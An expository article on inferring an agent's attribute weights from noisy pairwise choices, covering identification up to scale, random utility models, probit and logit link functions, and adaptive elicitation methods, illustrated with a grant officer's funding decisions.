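# Inferring an Agent's Value Weights from Noisy Choices: Random Utility, Link Functions and Identification up to Scale

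## Background: weights, scores and what choices can show

Inferring value weights from choices means working out how much each feature of an agent's options counts in its decisions, using only a record of what it chose. The agent may be a person, a household or a committee. Economists do this to estimate what a commuter would pay for a shorter journey, and decision analysts do it to help an organisation rank projects. A record of choices is limited evidence because each entry shows which option the agent preferred but not by how much, and people often change their answer when asked the same question again.

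### Attributes, weights and scores

Suppose a grant officer must choose which of two projects to fund. She compares them on two attributes, which are features of an option that can be expressed as numbers. Here the attributes are the project's benefit to health and its benefit to nature, each on a scale from 0 to 10. To score a project, she multiplies each attribute by a value weight and adds the results. Her weights, which the observer does not know, are 3 for health and 1 for nature, written w = (3, 1).

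Project A has a health benefit of 6 and a nature benefit of 4. Project B has 4 for health and 9 for nature. Their scores are:

- Project A: 3 × 6 + 1 × 4 = 22
- Project B: 3 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 21

We can make the same comparison more quickly with the attribute difference d, which is A's attributes minus B's. Here d = (2, −5). Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives w·d = 3 × 2 + 1 × (−5) = 1, the difference between the scores 22 and 21.

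In the weighted-score model, the agent always chooses the option with the higher weighted sum, so the officer funds A whenever w·d is above zero. Her choice depends only on the gap between the two sums. If she added 100 points to every project's total, her choices would stay the same, and an observer could not detect the extra points from them. People who advise on decisions also commonly add up weighted attributes. Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes an option's value as typically the sum of its scores on several attributes.

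### Agents that change their answers

An officer who followed the weighted-score model would fund A over B every time. Suppose instead that she funds A on Monday but B on Thursday, when choosing between the same two projects. Monday's choice requires w·d to be positive and Thursday's requires it to be negative, so, leaving aside an exact tie, this single reversal rules out every possible set of weights.

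Such reversals are normal in experiments. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, trace the first report to Amos Tversky, who in 1969 showed people ten pairs of monetary gambles twenty times each and found that many gave different answers to the same pair. In their own experiment, people chose between lotteries and answered some questions three times. 90 per cent of participants changed their answer at least once when other questions separated the repeats, and 71 per cent did so when the repeats came in a row and were announced beforehand. In a short follow-up on dividing money between participants, which is closer to the grant officer's job, 42 per cent varied their answers over three repeats in a row.

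To learn from such an agent, the observer needs a second model that allows for the variation. A random utility model adds a random term to each option's score, and the agent chooses the option with the higher total on that occasion. A link function F is increasing and converts the score difference into the probability of choosing the first option.

In symbols, P = F(w·d/s), where P is the probability that the officer funds the first project and s is the noise scale, the spread of the random term measured in score points. A one-point gap in score affects the choice strongly if s is a tenth of a point and very little if s is twenty points. The distribution of the random term determines the shape of F.

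This picture may be wrong about why choices vary. Agranov and Ortoleva sort the explanations into three families: people's tastes may shift between occasions, people with stable tastes may make mistakes, or people may vary their answers on purpose, for instance to hedge. They favour deliberate variation for most of their participants, because a person whose tastes stay the same for a minute has no other reason to give different answers to the same question asked three times in a row. They also concede that a random utility model with a fresh shock at every question would fit their data. P = F(w·d/s) describes how often the grant officer chooses each project, whatever the reason her choices vary, so the dispute matters less to someone observing her than it might seem. But it does affect what s means, because spread that comes from hedging does not measure error.

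They also found that people varied their answers almost exclusively on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, yet the gap in expected utility between the lotteries did little to predict how much the answers varied. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and found that it was associated with conflicts between salient attributes, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, and that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. If grant officers are similar, they could waver more over one pair of projects than over another with the same score gap, and a formula with a single noise scale for all comparisons would be too simple.

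### Identification and estimation

If the officer sees projects A and B on twenty separate days and funds A on fourteen of them, the observer's best guess at P is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. After two thousand days, the standard error would be about 0.01. Estimation means making such a guess from a finite sample and measuring how precise it is.

A model and a given kind of data identify a quantity if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. The distinction between identification and inference goes back to Koopmans (1949), who in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* asked the reader to imagine full knowledge of the probability distribution behind the observations, "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". A larger sample cannot determine anything that remains undetermined at that limit. Basse and Bojinov (2020),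 in *A general theory of identification*, describe identification as being about "what" can be learned from data and inference as being about "how" to learn it. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many meanings in econometrics, adds that identification logically comes first, because a parameter that is not identified has no consistent estimator, meaning no procedure that is sure to converge on the true value as the data grow.

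The twenty days show why the order matters. Suppose the observer knows P for projects A and B exactly, and also knows F and that s is 1. The probability then fixes the score difference at 1. But weights of (3, 1), (8, 3) and (0.5, 0) all give that difference; for example, 8 × 2 − 3 × 5 = 1. The last set belongs to an officer who cares nothing for nature. No number of extra days with the same two projects would distinguish these three officers, but a new pair with d = (1, −2) would, because their score differences would be 1, 2 and 0.5, and they would fund the first project at three different rates.

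An estimate can be close to the truth even when the data do not identify the target, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out for causal effects, but the observer would have no way of knowing that it was close. The same paper stresses that identification is always relative to a target, a kind of data and a set of assumptions, so the question "are the weights identified?" is incomplete until all three are stated.

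Much of the later argument rests on a few related terms.

Two sets of parameter values are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same probabilities for everything the observer could see. An officer with weights (3, 1) and noise scale 1 is observationally equivalent to one with weights (6, 2) and noise scale 2, because w·d/s is the same for every pair of projects. Koopmans illustrated the idea with a prankster who knows a market's true supply and demand equations, mixes them in arbitrary proportions and presents the mixtures as the originals. If the mixtures have the form that the model prescribes, no amount of price data can distinguish them from the true equations.

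The weights are *identified up to scale* if unlimited data would determine them except for multiplication by an unknown positive number. For example, the observer might know that w is (3, 1) or some positive multiple of it, such as (6, 2) or (0.3, 0.1). The observer then knows the direction of w, and therefore every ratio between the weights. A convention called a normalisation can pick one of these multiples to write down.

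A parameter is *partially identified* if unlimited data narrow it only to a set of values, not to a single one. If an officer who never errs always funds A over B, and she gives nature some positive weight, then her weight on health must be more than 2.5 times her weight on nature. Further choices between A and B can't narrow that ratio any more. Lewbel gives an example from household budgets. If food takes 30 per cent of spending on average, the average share of clothing lies between 0 and 70 per cent.

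Strictly, identification up to scale is a case of partial identification in which the remaining set is a single ray of proportional vectors. It deserves its own name because the data still determine much about the weights, including their ratios. Basse and Bojinov define any function of the unknowns as identified when it takes the same value for all values of the unknowns that would have produced the data. If (3, 1) with noise 1 and (6, 2) with noise 2 both fit the officer's choices, her full weights are not identified, but their ratio is, because it is 3 in both cases.

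Koopmans already described a case of this kind. In his fourth example, demand for a good depends on its price, this year's income and last year's income, while supply depends only on price. Blending the two equations changes the coefficient on price, so the data cannot determine it. But income appears only in the demand equation, so blending multiplies both income coefficients by the same number. The data can therefore still determine their ratio, which measures the relative importance of past and present income.

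### Weights carry units

The officer's weight on health is 3 points of score per point of health benefit, so it depends on the scale used to measure health. Suppose the funding agency starts recording health from 0 to 100 and leaves the nature scale unchanged. Project A's health benefit becomes 60. For the officer to keep choosing as before, her weight on health must fall from 3 to 0.3. A's score is then still 0.3 × 60 + 4 = 22. Every other score also stays the same, so no choice changes.

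The ratio of her health weight to her nature weight has nevertheless fallen from 3 to 0.3. Saying that health matters three times as much to her as nature, or 0.3 times as much, therefore means nothing unless the attribute scales are stated. With the scales stated, both ratios mean that she would give up at most three points of nature benefit for one point of health benefit on the old scale, which equals ten points on the new one.

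Changing the units of one attribute changes the direction of the weights, but the observer knows the units and can convert back. Identification up to scale is a different matter, because multiplying all the weights by a common number leaves their direction unchanged, and the observer may be unable to infer that number from any choices.

People asked directly for weights adjust them poorly for the scales of the attributes. Decision analysts often rescale each attribute so that the worst option under consideration gets 0 and the best gets 1, which means each weight must be multiplied by the width of its attribute's original range. If health and nature both run from 0 to 10 among the projects under consideration, the officer's rescaled weights are 30 and 10. If health runs only from 5 to 7 in a new shortlist and nature's range stays the same, the weights become 6 and 10, although her values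 have not changed. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that directly stated "importance" weights did not respond to the range at all. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found some adjustment with both of the methods it tested, but less than the theory requires, and the shortfall was smaller for a regression procedure than for direct ratio judgements. These results are a reason to ask people to choose between concrete projects rather than to state how important each attribute is, since a choice between A and B specifies the attribute levels.

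### What the observer takes as known

We assume throughout that the observer knows every option's attributes, on the same scales and with the same values that the agent uses. If an officer privately rated A's health benefit at 5 where the file has 6, the observer would infer the wrong weights for her.

The score is also linear in the attributes, which restricts the preferences the agent can have. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Smith (2022) refer to the standard condition behind an additive score, mutual preferential independence. It requires that how the agent trades some attributes against each other not depend on the levels of the rest. For example, if the agency added jobs created as a third attribute, the officer would have to trade health against nature at the same rate whether a project created many jobs or none.

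A linear score can represent nonlinear preferences, because the observer can transform the attributes before weighting them. If the officer values each tenfold increase in the number of patients equally, the health attribute can be the logarithm of that number, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 patients count as 1, 2 and 3. Dyer and Smith describe a study in which project teams first agreed on the shape of each attribute's value function (straight, concave, convex or s-shaped), and analysts then weighted the values and added them up. The product of two attributes can also be an attribute. But the observer has to know the right transformation, because part of the error from a wrong one would end up in the weights.

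What can an observer learn about w from the choices of an agent that never errs? If the agent does err, which assumptions about F and s let the observer determine the weights relative to the noise, which let the observer determine only the direction of w, and which leave a range of possible directions? For which purposes is knowing the direction enough?

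## What error-free choices reveal about the weights

If the grant officer never errs, as the weighted-score model assumes, the observer learns the sign of w·d from each of her choices.

### Each choice cuts the space of weights in two

Each possible pair of weights is a point on a graph, with the health weight on the horizontal axis and the nature weight on the vertical axis. For a given attribute difference d, the points where w·d = 0 form a straight line through the origin, perpendicular to d. With three attributes they form a plane, and this section uses "plane" for any number of attributes. Weights on one side of the plane lead the officer to fund the first project and weights on the other side lead her to fund the second, so her choice shows which side her weights are on.

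She first chooses between a pair of projects with d = (1, −2), meaning that the first project has one more point of health benefit and two fewer points of nature benefit. The score difference is 3 − 2 = 1, so she funds the first. The observer, who doesn't know the weights, learns that the health weight is more than twice the nature weight. The next pair has d = (1, −4). The score difference is 3 − 4 = −1, so she refuses the first project, and the observer learns that the health weight is less than four times the nature weight. Twice the nature weight must then be less than four times the nature weight, which is true only if the nature weight is positive. The two choices therefore also show that she values nature, which the observer had not assumed.

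At d = (1, −3) the two scores are equal. If the officer reports that she is indifferent, her weights lie on the plane itself and the ratio is exactly 3. A reported tie is more informative than any single choice, but an observer who sees only which project gets the money cannot recognise a tie, because the officer has to fund one of the projects even when she is indifferent.

### Finitely many choices leave a cone

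Each choice leaves half of the space of possible weights, and a series of choices leaves the region where these halves overlap. This region is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of any set of weights in it. After the choices at (1, −2) and (1, −4), the cone is a wedge about 12.5 degrees wide between the directions (2, 1) and (4, 1). In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use the same geometry to fit the weights by which a machine-learning system scores its own behaviour, using a person's answers to narrow the cone.

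With two or more attributes, no finite number of strict choices can reduce the cone to a single direction. Suppose the chosen option comes first in every pair, so that w·d is always positive. Let g be the smallest of these score differences and L the length of the longest d. If the distance between w and some other weights v is less than g/L, then v·d differs from w·d by less than (g/L) × L = g for every pair. So v·d is still positive, and an officer with weights v would have made all the same choices. The observed choices therefore fit all the weights in a small ball around w, which contains many directions.

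In the example, g is 1 and L is √17, so every weight vector within 0.24 of (3, 1) fits the two choices. These include (3, 1.2), with a ratio of 2.5, and (3, 0.8), with a ratio of 3.75.

### Choices over every difference leave one direction

Now suppose the observer could see the officer's choice for every possible d. Let v be a rival set of weights that points in a different direction from w, and let θ be the angle between them. Shrink or stretch both vectors to length 1 and subtract:

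d = w/|w| − v/|v|

Then w·d = |w|(1 − cos θ) is positive and v·d = −|v|(1 − cos θ) is negative. The two officers disagree about this pair, so seeing the choice eliminates v. The same argument works for every rival with a different direction. For w = (3, 1) and v = (2, 1), d ≈ (0.054, −0.131), which is almost parallel to (2, −5), the difference between projects A and B. The officer with weights (3, 1) prefers A by one point, and the one with weights (2, 1) prefers B by one point.

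Error-free choices don't reveal the length of w. If v = kw for some positive k, then v·d = k(w·d), which has the same sign as w·d for every d. Officers with weights (3, 1), (300, 100) and (0.03, 0.01) would therefore agree about every pair of projects. In the weighted-score model, the weights are identified only up to scale, and more error-free choices can't narrow them further.

Shi and Knox normalise the weights to length 1, which turns (3, 1) into about (0.95, 0.32). Another common convention makes the weights sum to 1, which gives (0.75, 0.25). Neither set of weights measures how strongly the officer feels.

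The proof needs choices in every direction of d, although the differences can be tiny. Real scoring systems may not offer every direction. If the agency records only whole-number scores from 0 to 10, each choice compares the officer's ratio with a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most 10, and no such fraction lies between 3 and 10/3. If her true ratio were 3.1, even an unlimited record would leave her weights only partially identified.

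### Comparisons with a foregone answer

Often the observer knows that the weights are not negative. A grant officer may care little for nature, but she is unlikely to mark a project down for helping it. Under this assumption, the observer learns nothing about the weights from a pair in which one project is better on every attribute. If d = (2, 3), then w·d is 2 times one non-negative number plus 3 times another, so it cannot be negative. The line perpendicular to d does not pass through the inside of the quadrant where the weights must lie, so the choice rules out none of the possible weights.

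A pair is useful only if one option is better on one attribute and worse on another. The size of the trade-off also matters. Once the observer knows that the ratio lies between 2 and 4, the choice is as predictable for a pair with d = (1, −1) as for one with d = (2, 3).

### Learning from pairs the observer did not choose

Observers often cannot choose which pairs the agent compares. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study this "passive" case in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, assuming that an unknown process draws the pairs at random and that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They separate two goals: predicting the agent's choices on new pairs from the same process, and finding weights close to the true ones.

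When answers contain no errors, prediction is fairly easy. Treat each recorded pair as a point d, labelled with whether the officer funded the first project. Her true weights define a plane that separates the two kinds of point, so predicting her choices amounts to finding a good separating plane, a problem that learning theorists solved long ago. With m attributes, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to

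(m + log(1/δ))/ε

where ε is the share of new pairs on which the observer may be wrong and δ is the allowed risk of missing that target. Doubling the number of attributes at most doubles the number of examples.

No such guarantee exists for the weights. Ge and colleagues prove this with a process that supplies only pairs in which one option is better on every attribute. Every officer gives the same answers to those pairs, so the observer's guess cannot depend on who the officer is. One officer might have weights (1, 0) and another (0, 1). These are √2 apart, so any guess is at least √2/2, or about 0.71, from one of them, however many pairs the observer sees. This is a worst case, and passive data can still be useful. If the differences between options scatter over all directions, a long enough record narrows the cone as far as the observer likes.

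Noise can even help here, since Ge and colleagues also show that a known link function lets an observer learn from pairs like these.

### Good predictions with the wrong weights

In that worst case, an observer could predict every choice correctly without finding the weights, because the choices were never in doubt. Less extreme records have the same problem. Suppose that in this year's pairs, the project with more health benefit never scores more than two points lower on nature for each extra point of health. Officers with weights (3, 1) and (30, 1) would both fund that project every time, so an observer could predict either officer perfectly with the other's weights. If next year brings a pair with d = (1, −10), the first officer's score difference is −7 and the second's is 20, so they would choose different projects.

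How well an observer with the wrong weights can predict choices depends on how the differences d are spread. If every direction of d is equally likely, two sets of weights disagree on a share θ/π of the pairs, where θ is the angle between them in radians. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) derives this from the symmetry of the sphere. The angle between (3, 1) and (2, 1) is about 8 degrees, so an observer who took the ratio to be 2, which is a third too low, would still predict about 95.5 per cent of the officer's choices.

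When the differences between options are well spread, an observer who predicts nearly every choice correctly must have nearly the right direction for the weights. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) extends this result to a broad family of distributions that includes the normal, provided that they are centred on zero with equal spread in every direction. For these distributions, the rate of disagreement is at least a fixed constant times the angle between the estimated and true weights.

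The guarantee fails when the available pairs never differ along some direction. If every project in a health programme has the same nature benefit, the second entry of d is always zero and the nature weight never affects a choice. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for agents that act in simulated environments in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment offers attribute differences that can't be built by scaling and adding those in the first, then even unlimited error-free feedback from the first leaves some weights that feedback from the second would rule out.

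They also tested the practical consequence on 50 small grid worlds with the same true weights but different layouts, holding out 10. When they chose layouts and questions based on the new constraints each would add, the learned weights led to optimal behaviour in the held-out layouts. With the same number of questions drawn at random across layouts, behaviour fell short of optimal for every type of feedback they tried.

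The differences must span every direction, but that isn't enough when the observer sees only choices. For example, (1, −2) and (1, −4) span the plane, yet they still leave every weight ratio between 2 and 4 possible.

### Choosing the questions

An observer who can choose the pairs does much better. Ge and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the weights by bisection, which locates a number by repeatedly checking whether it is above or below the middle of the remaining range.

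Scaled to sum to 1, the grant officer's weights are (0.75, 0.25). The observer only has to find the health share, which at first could be anywhere between 0 and 1. To test whether it is above some value t, the observer offers a pair on which an officer with weights (t, 1 − t) would be indifferent, such as one with d = (1 − t, −t) or any positive multiple of it. The first four questions might go as follows, with score differences calculated from the original weights (3, 1).

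| Range of health share | Midpoint | d | Score difference | Project funded | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 2 | First | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | (1, −3) | 0 | First, by chance | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | (1, −7) | −4 | Second | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.8125 | (1.5, −6.5) | −2 | Second | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

The second question produces a tie, but the search still works because the true value stays on the edge of the range. After ten questions the range is less than 0.001 wide, so the ratio of the weights is between 3 and about 3.02.

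With m attributes, the weights that sum to 1 fill a region with m − 1 dimensions. The algorithm works along one axis of that region at a time. It finds the two ends of the surviving region along the axis, places a cut halfway between them, and calculates the difference d that is perpendicular to every set of weights on the cut. The observer then builds two options that differ by d and discards the side of the cut that the agent's choice rules out. When the width along the axis is down to 2ε/√(m − 1), the algorithm moves to the next axis. After the last axis, the true weights lie inside a box with sides of that length. The centre of the box is ε from each corner, so it estimates the true weights to within ε.

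The number of questions grows in proportion to m log(√m/ε). For ten attributes and ε = 0.01, eight halvings on each of nine axes are enough, for a total of 72 questions. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 30 more. The proof also holds if each cut misses the middle of the range by up to a tenth of its width, because every answer still removes at least two fifths of the range.

All this assumes that the observer can build an option with whatever attributes the next question needs. The observer can do this with hypothetical projects, but then the questions are about projects that no one has proposed.

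### Polyhedral elicitation

Market researchers developed a similar idea for conjoint analysis, in which they infer how much a customer values each feature of a product from choices between products. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004) describes a method that chooses each question based on the respondent's earlier answers, to quickly shrink the set of weights consistent with them. Each answer adds a flat boundary to this set, so the set is a polyhedron. The method finds a central point of the polyhedron and its approximate longest axis, then looks for two products whose comparison splits the polyhedron roughly in half across that axis.

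Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) report in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* that this method works well in practice, but that no one had proved the region must shrink to a point, because successive cuts can be nearly parallel. Their own method prevents nearly parallel cuts by choosing the cuts first and deriving the questions from them.

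Wei and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the weights to sum to 1. The last weight is then 1 minus the sum of the others, so the search can leave it out. In each round they find the smallest ball that encloses the surviving region and make perpendicular cuts through its centre, one for each remaining dimension. Suppose c is the centre and a cut is perpendicular to a direction α. The matching question compares two options that differ by −α·c on the last attribute and by −α·c + αᵢ on each other attribute i. If v is the vector of weights without the last one, the difference in the options' scores is α·(v − c), which changes sign exactly at the cut.

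They illustrate this with a simulated decision maker whose weights are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). In the first question, d = (−0.7, 0.7, 0.08), which gives a score difference of 0.234, so she takes the first option. Four answers shrink the region of possible values for the first two weights from a triangle with two sides of length 1 to roughly a square with sides of 0.31.

Multiplying the weights by a positive number can make them sum to 1 only if their total is already positive, whereas any nonzero weights can be scaled to length 1. For example, an agent with weights (1, −2) likes the first attribute and dislikes the second twice as much, and no positive multiple of these weights sums to 1. Making the weights sum to 1 therefore suits cases where the total is known to be positive, as it is for an officer who values at least one attribute and dislikes none.

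For three or more attributes, Wei and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the radius of the enclosing ball by at least a fixed proportion. They believe this is the first such convergence result for a deterministic polyhedral method, though the bisection theorem of Ge and colleagues already gave a stronger guarantee for a closely related method. With ten non-negative weights and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound from Wei and colleagues is about 800 questions, while the one from Ge and colleagues is 72. The two bounds use slightly different measures of error, and actual performance may be much better than a worst-case bound. Shi and Knox use established methods from convex optimisation, and the number of questions they need also grows only a little faster than the number of attributes.

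These methods are efficient because each question splits the region of weights that are still possible, but this also means that a wrong answer never shows up as a contradiction. Whichever answer the officer gives, some weights remain possible, so her answers are always consistent with one another, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. Suppose she mistakenly funds the second project in the first question in the table. The observer then places her health share between 0 and 0.5. Her later answers are all correct, but each moves the estimate up towards 0.5, and the observer concludes that she weighs health and nature equally. In a passive record, repeated pairs might have exposed the mistake. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) report that polyhedral choice questions improved accuracy when response errors were low but not when they were high.

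## From scores to probabilities: random utility models and link functions

An observer who expects some wrong answers needs to know how often they occur and on which pairs. The formula P = F(w·d/s) gives both once F is known, and F can be derived from the distribution of the random terms.

### Adding a random term to each score

Suppose the officer's total for a project on a given day is its score plus s·e, where e is a random number and s is the noise scale. Write x₁ and x₂ for the attributes of the two projects. She funds the first project when

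w·x₁ + s·e₁ > w·x₂ + s·e₂

Collecting the scores on one side and the random terms on the other, then dividing by s, gives

e₂ − e₁ < w·d/s

Let F(z) be the probability that e₂ − e₁ is below z. She then funds the first project with probability P = F(w·d/s).

Suppose s = 1 and Monday's random terms are 0.3 for project A and 0.1 for project B. The totals are 22.3 and 21.1, so she funds A. If Thursday's terms are −0.4 and 0.9, the totals are 21.6 and 21.9, so she funds B, even though her weights are the same on both days.

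The derivation assumes that the random terms have the same distribution whatever the projects' attributes. These terms can include things she knows about a project that the observer doesn't, so her choices need not be unpredictable to her. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person who draws a new utility function at each choice produces the same choice probabilities as a population whose members have fixed but different utility functions and choose once each. Economists liked the population reading because each person in it has consistent preferences.

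### What a link for pairs must satisfy

F must increase with z, because raising the first project's score should make the officer more likely to fund it. If the order of the projects in the file makes no difference, F must also satisfy F(z) + F(−z) = 1. When A comes first, she funds A with probability F(z). Putting B first changes the sign of d, so she funds B with probability F(−z). She always funds exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Setting z to zero then gives F(0) = 1/2.

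This symmetry holds whenever the random terms are independent and have the same continuous distribution, because swapping e₁ and e₂ does not change the distribution of their difference. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits H. A. David with a general class of models for pairs that relies on the same condition. An officer who favours whichever project is at the top of the file violates it, because she would fund the first of two equally good projects more than half the time.

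For some distributions of the random term, the link stops increasing once the score gap is large enough. If e is equally likely to be anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, then e₂ − e₁ never exceeds 1, and the officer never errs when the score gap is larger than s. The observer then can't tell a gap of 2s from a gap of 20s. The normal and logistic links keep increasing however large the gap.

### Thurstone and the probit link

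The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He concluded that the impression a sample makes on an observer fluctuates around its most common value, and he called the standard deviation of these impressions the sample's discriminal dispersion.

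If the impressions follow a normal distribution, so does the difference between them. Let S₁ and S₂ be the average impressions of two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ their dispersions, and r the correlation between the fluctuations. The probability that the observer prefers the first sample is

P = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit link.

In Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, the dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero, so the denominator is √2 (about 1.41) times the common dispersion. Suppose the grant officer funds A over B on 70 per cent of days. Φ reaches 0.70 at 0.524, so A's score is 0.524 × 1.41 ≈ 0.74 dispersions above B's. Since the true gap is one point, the dispersion is about 1.35 points. The s in Φ(w·d/s) is the standard deviation of the difference, about 1.91 points.

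The correlation matters because some fluctuations cancel out. Thurstone observed that a generous mood makes both handwriting samples look better, whereas contrast makes one look worse when the other looks unusually good. The standard deviation of the difference is 1.41 times the dispersion when r is 0, but only 1 times the dispersion when r is 0.5. If an officer's moods raised every project's total equally, they would never change her choice. The noise scale therefore measures only the variation that affects comparisons.

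Thurstone also considered samples with unequal dispersions. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which one gap is one and a half times as large as another, yet both produce the same preference rate, 71 per cent.

Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the definition of his scale, not as an assumption. Handwriting excellence had no existing scale, so he could space the samples to make the impressions normal. This definition could still fail a test, because the same spacing had to produce normal impressions for every sample. In *The Measurement of Value*, he described his unit of measurement as "frankly subjective". Someone observing the grant officer can't choose the spacing this way. The officer's scores are weighted sums of known attributes, and changing their spacing to make the noise normal would make them nonlinear in those attributes, so normal noise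 is a real assumption about her.

### Bradley, Terry and the logistic link

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, when Bradley was working on statistical methods for taste tests. Tasters tire quickly, so it is easier for them to compare two samples than to rate many. The model gives each item a positive number π, its worth, and the probability that a taster prefers item 1 to item 2 is

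π₁/(π₁ + π₂)

According to Bradley, Zermelo seems to have proposed this formula first, in a 1929 paper on chess competitions.

Bradley illustrates the method with a taste test of four versions of a product. The data contain 372 comparisons, but none between versions 3 and 4. The estimated worths of versions 1 to 4 are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the model predicts that tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4 about 62 per cent of the time. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model. For example, the model predicts about 24 wins for version 1 in its 140 comparisons with version 2, and the actual number was 28.

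In a smaller example, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other in seven of ten. Their pooled choices showed little difference between the diets because the judges' tastes partly cancelled out.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π₁ gives 1/(1 + π₂/π₁). If z is the difference between the logarithms of the two worths, this equals

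F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

which is the logistic link. The logarithm of an item's worth therefore plays the part of its score divided by s. Bradley and Terry gave each item a separate worth, but the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, in *Bradley-Terry model*, describes an extension by A. Springall that makes the log worth a weighted sum of attributes. Applied to the grant officer, this is log π = w·x/s. Agresti (1992) writes the Bradley–Terry model in terms of log-odds, which for her equal w·d/s. With s = 1, each additional point of score multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

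Bradley and Terry's link also follows from a suitable distribution of random terms, although they did not start from such terms. Suppose the random term is below a with probability exp(−e^(−a)). This is the largest extreme value distribution, which has a long right tail and approximates the distribution of the highest of many independent draws from a normal or similar distribution.

Let z = w·d/s. If the first project's random term is a, the officer funds that project when the other term is below a + z, which has probability exp(−e^(−(a+z))). To find P, we average this probability over all values of a, using the density e^(−a)·exp(−e^(−a)):

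P = ∫ e^(−a) · exp(−e^(−a)(1 + e^(−z))) da

Substituting t = e^(−a) leaves a simple integral from zero to infinity:

P = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−z))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

### From coin tosses to certainty

For d = (1, −2), where the score difference is 1, the logistic link gives these probabilities at different noise scales:

| Noise scale s | w·d/s | Probability of funding the first project |
|---|---|---|
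| 20 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99995 |

As s grows, w·d/s approaches zero and the probability approaches 1/2, whatever the weights. As s shrinks towards zero, w·d/s grows without limit in magnitude, so the probability approaches 1 if the score difference is positive and 0 if it is negative. The weighted-score model is therefore the limit of the random utility model as the noise disappears. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows the same limits for larger menus, using a scale parameter equal to 1/s.

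Exact ties are an exception. For d = (1, −3) the officer's score difference is zero, so she funds each project with probability 1/2 at every noise scale, and the limit is 1/2 too. The weighted-score model does not specify which project she funds when the scores tie.

Under this model, noise makes the officer less reliable, but at every noise scale she still funds the higher-scoring project more than half the time. This is because F is increasing and equals 1/2 at zero, so P is above 1/2 exactly when w·d is positive. Ties aside, a record of only which project she usually funds would therefore be the same as if she chose without noise.

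The distance of P from 1/2 provides information that error-free choices lack. If the officer never errs, a pair with d = (2, 3) provides no information about non-negative weights. At s = 5, however, an officer with weights (3, 1) would fund the first project 86 per cent of the time and one with weights (1, 3) 90 per cent, so an observer who knows the link can tell them apart.

### Why logit and probit coefficients differ

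Analysts who fit both links to the same choices usually find that the logit coefficients are about 1.6 to 1.8 times the probit ones. This ratio reflects the different units the two links use for z, not a change in the officer's values.

The standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1. Each standard extreme-value term has variance π²/6 (here π is the number 3.14…, not a worth), so the difference between two independent terms has variance π²/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.81. Matching the standard deviations of the two distributions therefore gives a factor of about 1.81. Matching their slopes at zero gives a smaller factor, about 1.6, because the logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 there and the normal curve about 0.399. The logistic z must therefore be about 1.6 times as large as the normal z to move the probability the same small distance from 1/2.

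The exact factor depends on the probability:

| Probability | z for the logistic link | z for the probit link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |

A fitted coefficient averages over the pairs in the data, so logit and probit coefficients usually differ by a factor near the middle of this range. If the officer's choices follow the logistic link with s = 1, a logit analysis of a long record gives weights of about (3, 1), while a probit analysis might give (1.8, 0.6).

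After this adjustment, the curves are so similar that ordinary samples rarely distinguish them. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in applications, and cites a 1958 comparison using tests of typewriter carbon paper. The models differ most in the probability they give to large mistakes. For a pair with d = (3, −2), the officer's score difference is 7. With s = 1, the logistic link implies that she funds the worse project about once in 1,100 choices. The normal curve that matches it in the middle, with z divided by 1.7, implies that she does so about once in 50,000. A few errors on easy pairs can therefore affect a probit estimate much more than a logit one.

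### Choosing from three or more options

In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived a formula for choice probabilities from an axiom rather than from a random term. The axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added to the menu. Each option's probability is then its positive value divided by the sum of the values of all the options on the menu. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

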